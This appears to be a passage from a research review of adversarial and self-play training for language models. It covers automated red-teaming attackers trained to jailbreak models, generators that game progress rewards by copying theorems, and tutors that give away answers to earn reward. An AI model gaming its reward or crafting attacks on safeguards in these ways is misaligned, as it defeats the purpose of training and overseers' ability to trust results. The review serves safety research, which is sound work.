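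The contractors' instructions help explain this. The researchers had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the continuation injurious. The easiest way is to describe an injury so indirectly that even a person might hesitate to call it one. In one typical example, a character hints that someone else slit a person's throat the day before. The instructions rewarded failures regardless of severity and mostly produced borderline cases. The researchers suggested rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures instead.

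They also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools, so contractors could keep repeating simple tricks that worked. The researchers suspect much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attack tools. This would make it more likely to flag text that looked like an attack, but no better at classifying ordinary stories. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to write attacks that looked like normal text.

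The classifier was also a weak point, because it was small and had only about 6,000 adversarial examples to learn from. At a threshold of 50%, it still judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation harmless, although people had labelled 79% of such rewrites in the training set as injurious. The researchers therefore did not claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work. Their results are better evidence that finding many failures is not enough if the classifier can't learn from them.

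A measured-gain reward based on random stories would have been close to zero for these examples, because the failure rate on such stories did not fall. The low reward might have revealed the problem earlier, but the researchers were also looking for failures too rare to appear in random stories.

### Choosing failures by measured gain

A recent system uses failure to find candidates and measured gain to choose among them. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, use a contextual bandit, which is a bandit algorithm that also receives a description of each option. The options are groups of similar failures, which they call failure modes. Each round has seven steps:

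1. A program takes a passage and a label, and looks up similar examples with each of the three labels. A language model uses them as a guide to write new hypotheses.
2. The learner labels each hypothesis, and the program discards those it gets right.
3. Three other language models check the remaining hypotheses. The program keeps one only if all three agree with the intended label.
4. A clustering algorithm groups the surviving failures by similarity. One cluster might contain mistakes about negation and another mistakes about numbers.
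5. The bandit receives a description of each cluster, including its size, the learner's average loss on it, how new it is and how well similar clusters have paid in the past. It then chooses which clusters to sample, up to a fixed number of examples.
6. The learner trains on a mixture of these examples and its original training data.
7. The program tests the learner and calculates the reward, which updates the bandit.

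The reward is:

G = robustness gain − a × forgetting − b × cost

The robustness gain is the change in accuracy on a validation set of difficult examples. Forgetting is any drop in accuracy on a validation set of ordinary examples, and cost is the share of its example budget that the bandit uses. The developer chooses the weights a and b. Suppose accuracy rises by 2 percentage points on the difficult set and falls by 0.5 on the ordinary set, and the bandit uses 60% of its budget. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the reward is 0.02 − 0.005 − 0.006 = 0.009.

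Every cluster chosen in a round receives the same reward, so a useless cluster can get a high reward if it is chosen alongside a good one. Retraining the learner separately for every cluster would avoid this, but it would take much more compute.

The learner was RoBERTa-base, a small version of RoBERTa, already trained on SNLI. The table shows its reported accuracy before and after further training, as well as results for versions of the method with one part changed.

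| Training | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| Randomly chosen clusters | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| Clusters chosen by the bandit | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |
| Bandit, but no original data | 90.54% | 79.12% | 69.21% |

Mixing in original data, the usual precaution against forgetting, added about two points on SNLI and Adversarial NLI and nearly three on MultiNLI. Forgetting is also a concern when attackers and defenders train together for safety. The best reported mixture is 1:4, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the larger share is original or adversarial.

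In principle, the comparison with the highest-loss clusters isolates the effect of choosing clusters by measured gain, because both versions start from the same validated failures, have the same budget, and differ only in the selection rule. Choosing the highest-loss clusters is close to rewarding failures, and the bandit, which chooses by measured gain, beat it by 1.6 to 2.5 points. This result would be good evidence for using measured gain if the numbers were reliable.

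There are strong reasons to doubt these accuracies. The same five researchers had described a simpler system a year earlier in *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It generates hypotheses in the same way, applies the same filter and the same three checkers, and adds the surviving failures to the training data. *VAULT* has no clusters, bandit or reward for improvement, yet its reported accuracies are also 92.60%, 80.95% and 71.99%. The two papers give identical figures for every mixture of original and adversarial data. Two different selection methods would almost never produce the same results to two decimal places across a whole table.

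The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, add to the problem. According to the 2026 paper, removing the clusters lowers accuracy on SNLI to 90.85%, but *VAULT* reached 92.60% without them. Its figures for the bandit without original data also appear in *VAULT*, which had no bandit. The overall gains therefore can't be credited to choosing by measured gain, and the comparison with the highest-loss clusters needs to be repeated independently before it can count as evidence.

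The starting accuracy on Adversarial NLI is also puzzling. The bandit's learner supposedly began at 75.04% after training on SNLI alone, while Nie and colleagues reported 31.1% for a RoBERTa model trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Kazoom and colleagues' own table lists only 57.87% for a much larger model trained on synthetic data. The two teams may have tested on different examples or counted the labels differently, but either way the 75% score is not comparable with the benchmark's published results.

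## Language-model self-play: difficulty against measured improvement

Kazoom and colleagues tried to compare the hardest failures with the most useful ones, but their figures are unreliable. Better comparisons come from experiments, none of them about safety, in which language models write their own mathematics and programming problems. Researchers call this self-play because the generator and the learner are usually copies of one model, or a single model with two different prompts. The judge is often a program that checks answers exactly, which removes a source of error that remains in safety training.

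### How current systems reward the generator

Language Self-Play, a method from Meta, comes closest to a pure failure reward. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one small Llama model wrote instructions and then answered each of them several times. A second model scored the answers, and the generator's reward was the negative of the average score.

The instructions became more extreme as training went on. After 500 rounds, the model generated a question about how Montessori classrooms handle student projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

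The trained model still improved, beating the original model in 40.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. An unchanged model would win about a third and tie another third. Conventional reinforcement learning on existing instructions reached 40.9%. In some other runs, the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one scoring model, the learner began answering most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to both players' rewards and report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The win rate with the quality score was 40.6%, so the score made little difference in the main experiment.

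In AR², the system that rewrites programming problems as stories, the learner's failure is only one of five parts of the generator's reward. Yeh and colleagues also give up to one point each for correct format, equivalence to the original problem, wording unlike the original, and wording unlike the previous version. Their learner solved 20.3% of problems from the AtCoder programming contests, against 19.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage on two other benchmarks was 0.8 and 0.7 points. Yeh and colleagues didn't test the five parts separately, so we can infer little about the effect of the failure reward from these small gains.

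*Absolute Zero* (2025) is the template for many later systems. A language model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output. The same model then tries to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The generator receives the failure reward, 1 − p, but only for problems the model solves on some attempts and not others, as in the restricted version described earlier.

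*Absolute Zero* calls this a learnability reward, but it is highest for problems that the learner rarely solves. The generator gets 0.875 for a problem the learner solves once in eight attempts, but only 0.5 for one it solves half the time. *CompassPlay* uses the clearer name "difficulty reward". The reward in R-Zero, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues, is closer to true learnability because it is highest for problems the learner solves about half the time.

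*Frontier Learning* applies regret to language models, using it to choose the difficulty settings of programs that produce reasoning problems. Models trained this way improved more than models trained on fixed pools of problems. Some of that benefit may come from the constant supply of new problems rather than from the regret signal.

### Hard problems that teach nothing useful

A difficulty reward excludes problems that are impossible for the learner, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining problems are useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play long enough to see the consequences. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

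For each theorem the learner hasn't yet proved, the generator writes a simpler, related one. The learner attempts every theorem eight times. The generator's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score. The difficulty score is 1 − p, where p is the learner's success rate on the new theorem, but it is set to zero if the learner never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. A frozen copy of the original model assigns the quality score by rating how relevant the new theorem is to the unproved one and how cleanly it is stated.

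Bailey and colleagues then removed the quality score. The generator increasingly produced theorems with long conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The learner could prove many more of these theorems than of those from the full system, which gave it more training data. However, it proved fewer of the target theorems.

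The researchers fitted curves to estimate where each version would level off, and got 67.1% of the targets with the quality score and 65.5% without it. Refitting a curve after randomly dropping half of the data moved its estimate by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty. But the version with the quality score was ahead throughout training, which makes the advantage more believable.

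A harsher test removed the quality score and also stopped showing the generator the unproved target theorems. The generator still produced many theorems that the learner found difficult but could sometimes prove. Practice on them made the learner better at something, but it did no better on the target theorems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lean had checked every proof, so faulty judging can't explain the result.

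Freezing the generator avoids this drift but creates a shortage of problems of intermediate difficulty. The learner soon mastered the problems that a frozen generator could write, and this version did worse than either version whose trained generator saw the unproved theorems. The way the learner is trained can also cause this shortage. When Bailey and colleagues used an algorithm that made the learner's answers nearly identical across attempts, success rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the generator had almost no reward to learn from.

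### Filtering out faulty problems

Python programs can be faulty in ways that Lean theorems can't. For example, a program may print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run, so no prediction of its output is reliably right. *Absolute Zero* therefore accepts only programs that run without errors and always give the same output. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this filter matters.

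The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the output of programs it wrote. The generator's reward was always 1 − p. The learner was rewarded in some runs for the correct output and in others for agreeing with its own other answers, which requires no answer key. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number.

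| Learner's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Correct output | Off | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Agreement | Off | below 1% | 18–38% |

In Python, removing the filter ruined the learner whatever its reward. The generator filled the training data with programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. Learners rewarded for agreement also learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In the artificial language, a learner rewarded for correct outputs was not ruined by removing the filter, because the language cannot express an ambiguous problem.

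In runs that rewarded agreement, Pu and colleagues let through a random share of the programs that the filter should have rejected. At 5%, test accuracy barely changed, although the learner's reward had already begun to diverge from its accuracy on the training problems. As the share rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 65% to 0.4%. A broader average over several kinds of test did not reveal this drop, staying at 33%, slightly above its starting level.

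Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on which data enters training, and that no reward is enough without a filter. But every generator in the experiments was rewarded for difficulty, so the results support that conclusion only for difficulty rewards. The reward used, 1 − p, can't distinguish an ambiguous program from a hard one. A reward for measured gain might be able to, because practice on ambiguous programs shouldn't improve results on a sound reference set.

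### SOAR and its two loops

Sundaram and colleagues built SOAR, the measured-gain system, to help a learner make progress on problems it could not solve at all. From two collections of competition mathematics, MATH and HARP, they kept only the problems that the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They put half of these in a training set, which also served as the reference set, and half in a test set. The test sets had 360 problems for MATH and 714 for HARP.

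The generator and the learner start as identical copies of the Llama model. In each round, the generator writes four batches of 64 problems with answers, without access to the hard problems. In the inner loop, which is the trial training described earlier, four copies of the learner train on each batch for about ten steps. The outer loop updates the generator, with the copies' average gain on the hard training problems as its reward, and runs for up to 200 rounds.

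The program normally discards the trained copies and starts the next round from the same learner. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, it instead finds the copy with the median gain on the best batch and makes that copy the new learner.

Promotion means that later problems have to help a learner that has already benefited from the earlier ones. Generators trained without promotion wrote less useful problems. Even the most successful runs promoted a copy only four times, so the batches that led to promotions together contained at most 256 problems.

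Sundaram and colleagues tested whether these problems were valuable in themselves by training fresh copies of the original model on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives pass@32, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training material | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's promoted batches | 18.9% | 12.3% |
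| Hard problems and 128 from SOAR's final generators | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Hard problems and 128 from difficulty-rewarded generators | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |

The promoted batches raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 points on HARP (before rounding), compared with training on the hard problems alone. On OlympiadBench, which SOAR had never used as a reference, pass@32 rose from 6.9% to 10.6% with the MATH batches and to 12.0% with the HARP batches.

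Extra computing might explain part of this. When Sundaram and colleagues trained directly on the MATH problems with four times as many answers per problem, the score rose by only 2.8 points. But a SOAR run still used far more computing than that, so the check is only partial.

Training on a random handful of ordinary competition problems (last row of the table) did better than SOAR on MATH and about as well on HARP. Problems from the untrained generator also helped, though less consistently. Much of the improvement therefore comes from simply having easier problems to practise on. The reward makes the generator supply good ones more reliably, which is useful mainly when no suitable collection already exists.

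### Measured gain against difficulty

Sundaram and colleagues call the reward they compared with SOAR's a learnability reward, but it uses the formula from *Absolute Zero*. They didn't test p(1 − p) or a pure failure reward, which would also have rewarded impossible problems, so we can't tell from their results how either would have done.

The two rows with 128 problems from finished generators give the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of material. Rewarding measured gain scored 5.0 points higher than rewarding difficulty on MATH and 1.6 points higher on HARP. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations on MATH of 3.7 points for measured gain and 7.5 for difficulty. On OlympiadBench, the gain-rewarded generators trained with HARP as their reference beat the difficulty-rewarded ones by 2 points, and those trained with MATH matched them.

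The large variation under the difficulty reward came partly from one bad generator. Sundaram and colleagues trained three generators with this reward. Some wrote very effective problems, but students trained on another's problems made little or no progress on any of the three collections. None of the eight generators rewarded for measured gain failed this way. This suggests that the difficulty reward may have contributed to the failure, but if one of the eleven generators had been bound to fail regardless of its reward, there was a 27% chance that it would be one of these three.

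The evidence that rewarding difficulty narrows the range of problems is stronger. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct items in a collection. A set of 128 problems from the untrained generator scored 35. Generators trained for measured gain scored between 32 and 35, while those trained for difficulty scored 10.8. The difficulty reward had led generators to write variations on a few themes, much as failure-seeking workers did in the question-answering study. Since both rewards used the same procedure and neither included a bonus for variety, the difference very probably comes from what each reward measures.

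Rewarding measured gain, however, produced fewer problems with correct answers. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the answers correct for about a third of SOAR's problems, against 55% for the difficulty-rewarded generators. One SOAR problem asks for the value of x in an equation that also contains an unknown y, and gives the answer as 3. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a stuck learner, the variety and structure of the questions matter more than whether the answers are correct.

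SOAR is a weak exception to the rule that self-play collapses without a strict filter. It checked only that each problem was in the right format and had a readable answer, but its copies of the model trained for just a few steps at a time, on a few hundred problems in all. Pu and colleagues trained for as many as 700 steps. Wrong answers could do harm over several hundred steps even if they do none over ten.

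### CompassPlay's cheaper estimate

*CompassPlay* replaces SOAR's trial training runs with gradient alignment, the estimate of learning progress described earlier. Its main experiment copies *Absolute Zero*'s set-up and changes only the generator's reward. A 7-billion-parameter coding model writes and solves programming tasks for 200 steps. The reference set is 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the generator never sees. Only tasks with mixed results can earn the alignment reward, so both versions exclude tasks that the learner always fails or always solves.

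The table shows average accuracy on three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks over the last quarter of training. In the row with no reward, the researchers trained the model to solve tasks but not to write them.

| Generator's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

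Averaged over three runs for each reward, rewarding alignment beat rewarding difficulty by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, and led on all eight benchmarks. The coding result was consistent between runs, but the mathematics result varied by about as much as the gain. The comparison with no reward rests on a single run, but it suggests that rewarding difficulty added only a little in coding and nothing in mathematics.

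The alignment reward's advantage in mathematics may come partly from extra information, since it used 32 mathematics problems and the difficulty reward used none. That explanation works less well for coding, where the reference problems gave no direct information about the tests.

Comparing the two rewards after equal numbers of steps also overstates the advantage of the alignment reward, because computing the gradients makes each step take about a third longer. A full run took 95 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) with alignment and 71 with difficulty. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both kinds of test. After 60 they were level, and after 69 alignment led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. A developer with a fixed computing budget would therefore get only a small benefit from the alignment reward, and only in a long run.

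The details of the estimate mattered as much as the choice of reward. In a comparison with one run per version, replacing the cosine with the plain inner product, which also rewards large gradients, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics. Accuracy with the inner product peaked partway through training and then declined.

The second experiment used the same 3,323 Lean theorems as Bailey and colleagues. With an alignment reward, the learner proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). The final totals were much closer, at 2,031 theorems with the alignment reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Each round adds very few new theorems by that stage, so a small difference in totals corresponds to a large difference in time. Each method had only one run, and another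 run could easily shift the totals by 21 theorems.

### The second attempt at SOAR

*CompassPlay* also compares its estimate with measured improvement, using SOAR. The researchers found no public code for SOAR, so they rebuilt it from its description and ran it once on their coding set-up, for 20 rounds. The rebuilt SOAR finished with 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, compared with 57.6% and 47.9% for the difficulty reward. It also scored below the untrained model on these tests.

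Rewarding measured improvement also took about 15 times as much compute per round as a step with the difficulty reward. The 20 rounds used 109 GPU-hours, and each required 16 short training runs and 17 tests on the reference set. In the original work, Sundaram and colleagues used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours per run, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a model less than half the size.

The rebuilt version departed from the original in five ways, which the researchers list:

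- The copies trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, using one answer per problem.
- Each step of the inner loop used only one type of programming task.
- Measured gain replaced the generator's entire reward, when it should have replaced only the difficulty part.
- In rounds that promoted a copy, the generator received no update.
- Promotion kept the copy's parameters but not the state of its optimiser, the record of past updates that helps set the size of the next ones.

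The first departure, having the learner produce one answer to each problem instead of 32, could matter a great deal because it makes the training signal much noisier. Ten steps may have changed the copies almost at random, in which case the generator's rewards would have reflected luck. The run was also only a tenth of the original's maximum length.

Sundaram and colleagues tested their models on problems that the original model had failed every time, whereas the rerun used ordinary benchmarks, on which the untrained model already did fairly well. The rerun's reference set contained only problems that the model had failed 32 times out of 32. Accuracy on such a set starts near zero and can hardly fall, so a batch that damaged the learner's ordinary skills would not have lowered the generator's reward.

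Both results could therefore be right. The rerun is weak evidence against rewarding measured gain, because one short run with five known departures can fail for many reasons. It is stronger evidence that the method is hard to use in practice, since a competent team that followed the published description spent more than its rivals and got a worse model. SOAR's results show that the approach can work on a small model stuck on very hard problems. For ordinary training, the only direct support for rewarding progress is the modest advantage of gradient alignment.

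### How generators game progress rewards

A generator rewarded for progress can still exploit shortcuts. In the Lean experiment, the generator starts from a theorem that the learner has already proved, and the learner's own proof serves as the reference. The generator can most reliably match the gradient of that proof by posing a theorem with the same proof. With a plain alignment reward, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies by round 75, and many differed from the originals only in their variable names. Under the difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by round 40, because a theorem that the learner can already prove tends to be easy.

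The remedy was to multiply alignment by a measure of novelty:

reward = alignment × (1 − overlap with the original)

Overlap is the share of words and symbols that the two statements have in common. A near-copy with an alignment of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a new theorem with an alignment of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.3. With this reward, copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. Up to round 115, this version had proved on average about 14 more theorems than the version with the difficulty reward. Plain alignment had proved 3 more than the difficulty reward despite the copying, and a reward for novelty alone had proved 8 fewer. Each version was run only once, so only the effect on copying is clear.

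Sundaram and colleagues had the same problem in early experiments, where SOAR's generator often copied the example questions they showed it. They solved it by showing the generator no questions. Hiding the reference set is harder in red teaming, where attackers often start from a list of harmful requests and rewrite them. If those requests also served as the reference set, an attacker rewarded for alignment would have a reason to leave them almost unchanged.

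In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained a language model to tutor another model in mathematics and rewarded it for how much the student improved. The student's parameters never changed, so any learning had to happen within the conversation. An earlier system had tested the student on the tutored problem while it could still see the tutor's words, so the tutor could earn the reward most easily by telling the student the answer.

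Macina and colleagues closed this loophole by testing the student on a new variant of the problem, with everything the tutor had said hidden. The student attempted the variant 16 times before the conversation and 16 times after it. For a student that improved, the reward was based on the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

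A student that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have a gain of 0.5. The full system also penalised tutors for factual errors and for giving away solutions. When the researchers removed these penalties, tutors gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, up from 31%. The student's gain stayed almost the same, at 0.23 compared with 0.25.

Telling no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so the reward did not push the tutor to stop. The experiment used one run of a small model for each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The underlying problem applies to any measured-gain reward, because two kinds of training that raise the score equally earn the same reward. In the shop example, one batch might teach the agent to recognise planted instructions, and another might teach it to ignore any document that mentions a prize. If the reference set contained no genuine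 prize notices, both batches could earn the same reward.

After training, the largest tutor also stopped gradually withdrawing its help and setting students work to do alone, as good teachers do. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the length of the exercise, since independent work helps students over many problems and the tutor was rewarded after one. SOAR has a similar limit. It tests each copy after about ten training steps, so a batch whose benefits take longer to appear earns no reward.

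## Safety training in which attackers are rewarded for failures

Rewarding failures is less likely to lead to impossible examples in safety training than in mathematics, because a model can nearly always decline a harmful request. The bigger danger is that the attacker (the generator) settles on a few kinds of attack that work.

According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Perez and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022, using a toxicity classifier's score as the attacker's reward. In 2024, Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty and called the approach curiosity-driven red teaming. Later that year, Beutel and colleagues gave the attacker a goal for each attack and extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. All three teams trained the attacker against a fixed learner.

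### An attacker that earns reward only for success

In November 2026, Tava measured how much variety an attacker loses when it is rewarded only for success. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A smaller model, the learner, answered them, and a classifier scored each attack 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 otherwise. After every two attacker updates, the learner trained briefly on some of the successful attacks.

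To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model turned every attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. Tava then calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request:

diversity retention = average distance for the trained attacker ÷ average distance for the untrained attacker

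A value of 1 means the attacker has lost no variety. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original learner rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. One family of attacks grew from 14% of all successes to 63%.

The attacks had also become longer, and this measure tends to rate longer texts as more alike. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was about 0.7, so length explains some of the loss but not most of it. All three runs trained the learner as well as the attacker, so it was unclear whether the changing learner had caused the narrowing or limited it.

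### Six possible causes

To find out, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three new runs that started from the same models and random seed. One trained both sides as before, one froze the learner, and one trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes its updates smaller. The table counts successful attacks against the original, untrained learner.

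| | Both train | Frozen learner | Both train, smaller attacker updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Co-training delayed the narrowing of the attacker's attacks by about six updates but did not prevent it. Halfway through, the co-trained attacker seemed to have kept most of its variety, but by the end it was almost as narrow as the attacker trained against a frozen learner. Smaller updates delayed the narrowing further, but the attacker trained with them was also slower to learn attacks that worked.

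Tava considered six mechanisms that could produce the narrowing:

- **The learner adapts.** As it learns to refuse some attacks, fewer remain that work. This can't be the main cause, because the attacker narrowed sooner when the learner never changed.
- **Some attacks have a lasting edge.** In every run, attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. The edge was about the same with a frozen learner, and it did not shrink noticeably after the learner trained.
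- **The reward reinforces whatever succeeded.** From the first update onwards, successful attacks were less varied than the attacks as a whole, so favouring them would reduce variety.
- **The program trains on a sample.** Each update used at most 512 attacks, which could have been an unrepresentative selection. They turned out to be as varied as the rest.
- **A few updates are very large.** These might have pushed the attacker into a corner. But the attacker with smaller updates narrowed too, so large updates can at most have given the other two a head start.
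- **The measurement misleads.** Adjusting for length raised the final figures by 0.05 to 0.14, which still left all three attackers narrower than they began.

In Tava's explanation, the lasting edge determines which attacks the attacker favours, and the reward makes those attacks more common with each update.

### How a small edge takes over

GRPO compares the 16 attacks on each request as a group, so the average advantage for a kind of attack is roughly its success rate minus the group's success rate, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

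Suppose the attacker writes two kinds of attack in equal numbers. Kind A succeeds 50% of the time and kind B 40%. The group's success rate is 45% and its standard deviation is about 0.5, so A's average advantage is +0.10 and B's is −0.10. The update makes A more common and B less common.

Once A makes up 85% of the attacks, the group's success rate is 48.5%. A's advantage has fallen to +0.03 because the group average it is compared with now consists mostly of A's own results, while B's has dropped to −0.17. B still works 40% of the time, and the learner still needs practice on it, but the update penalizes B more heavily than before.

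Tava's records show a similar sequence. In the co-trained run, attacks with the most common four-word opening had a clearly positive average advantage between updates 9 and 14. From update 17 their advantage was close to zero, while attacks with other openings averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 for several updates. By the last four updates, at least 83% of attacks began with the same four words, although attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time.

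Chance can speed up this narrowing at the start. If only one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a single lucky attack. In the first study's runs, such groups supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates. Their share was below 8% by the end, but the attackers were still narrowing.

### How strong this evidence is

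Each of the three new runs used a single random seed, and chance clearly affected the results. The co-trained and frozen-learner runs had identical settings until the learner's first update, yet their diversity retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The co-trained run's 0.891 is also the highest of four comparable results; the three runs in the first study were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. All four are well above the frozen-learner run's 0.496, so the delay is probably real, but the typical gap is likely to be smaller than the one between 0.891 and 0.496.

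A single classifier judged every attack, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. So the attacker's lasting advantage may come from the classifier's biases rather than a weakness in the learner.

The most important gap is that Tava never changed the reward. If the reward causes the narrowing, rewarding differences between attacks should preserve variety, but neither study tried this. The evidence that reinforcement drives the narrowing is correlational and inconsistent. In the first study's runs, families that were over-represented among the successes hardly grew faster in the next batch. In the new runs they did grow faster, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.65.

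The learner was also trained very lightly, with about 12 optimisation steps per update. In the later rounds it distinguished the preferred refusals from the harmful answers almost perfectly on its training examples, yet 57% to 65% of the co-trained attacker's new attacks still succeeded at the end. The attacker therefore had little incentive to try different attacks, and it might have had more if the learner had changed more.

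### Self-play with a faster-moving learner

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and the two roles train together throughout. Liu and colleagues compared it with an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by their similarity in meaning.

The difference was larger when another language model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic made up 86% of the attacks written against the fixed learner, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 against the fixed learner and 4.6 in self-play.

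These results suggest that a learner that keeps training can counteract the narrowing of attacks, but the comparison does not isolate that effect, because the attacker and defender share one model and training it to defend also changes the attacker. Private reasoning before each turn also mattered. When Liu and colleagues removed it, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other setup, including the attacker with a fixed opponent.

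Self-play also made the learner more resistant to attack. On the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, attacks succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter model 74% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. On DAN, another collection, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time after either method. Against an automated attacker that plans over several turns, self-play lowered the success rate only from 76% to 66%.

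Both methods mixed ordinary helpful answers into the training. Without those answers, self-play made the model even safer on WildJailbreak, at 27%, but its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 37% to 21%, compared with 38% when the answers were included. The safety game alone did too little to reward usefulness in conversation.

### Removing the easy attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, took more drastic steps to keep the attacker moving. Their method builds on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a form of training intended to produce many good solutions instead of only the best one. In red teaming, the attacker should ideally write each possible attack with this probability:

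probability of an attack ∝ its probability under the original model × exp(harmfulness score ÷ β)

The setting β determines how much more likely the attacker is to generate high-scoring attacks than low-scoring ones. With β = 0.1, for example, an attack that scores 0.9 is about 20 times as likely as an equally natural one that scores 0.6. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would therefore concentrate on the easiest attacks, and a real one may never find the harder ones.

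Active Attacks changes the scores by training the learner between rounds:

1. The attacker trains against the current learner, and the program saves every attack whose score passes a threshold.
2. The learner writes a refusal to each saved attack and trains on these refusals.
3. The program resets the attacker to its original state and clears its store of past experience.
4. The new attacker begins again against the improved learner. Attacks that worked in earlier rounds now earn little, so it has to find others.
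5. After the last round, the program trains the final learner on attacks from all the rounds together.

The attacks went from easy to hard over the rounds, although nobody measured difficulty or rewarded progress. Their variety increased with each round until it levelled off after about five. The extra training added only 6% to the running time.

Yun and colleagues trained learners on attacks from several methods and tested each learner against the attacks from all of them. On average across four models, learners trained with Active Attacks resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary GFlowNet, 82.9% for an attacker with a novelty reward and 81.5% for one rewarded only for harmfulness. All the reinforcement-learning methods used the same number of attempts, so the advantage did not come from a larger search. Nine other models, some of them far larger, also resisted at least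 97% of the test attacks after training on attacks found against a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The conference abstract of *Active Attacks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%. The two rates come from different pairings of attacker and learner, not from one pairing before and after a change. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a learner trained with the new method, while the new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a learner trained on GFlowNet attacks. Together, these rates are good evidence that the new attacks cover most of what the old ones covered, and a good deal more.

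The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the learner from the effect of resetting the attacker. Tava's attackers were never reset, and a reset probably matters, because an attacker that has nearly stopped writing most kinds of attack will struggle to rediscover them when the kind it uses most stops working.

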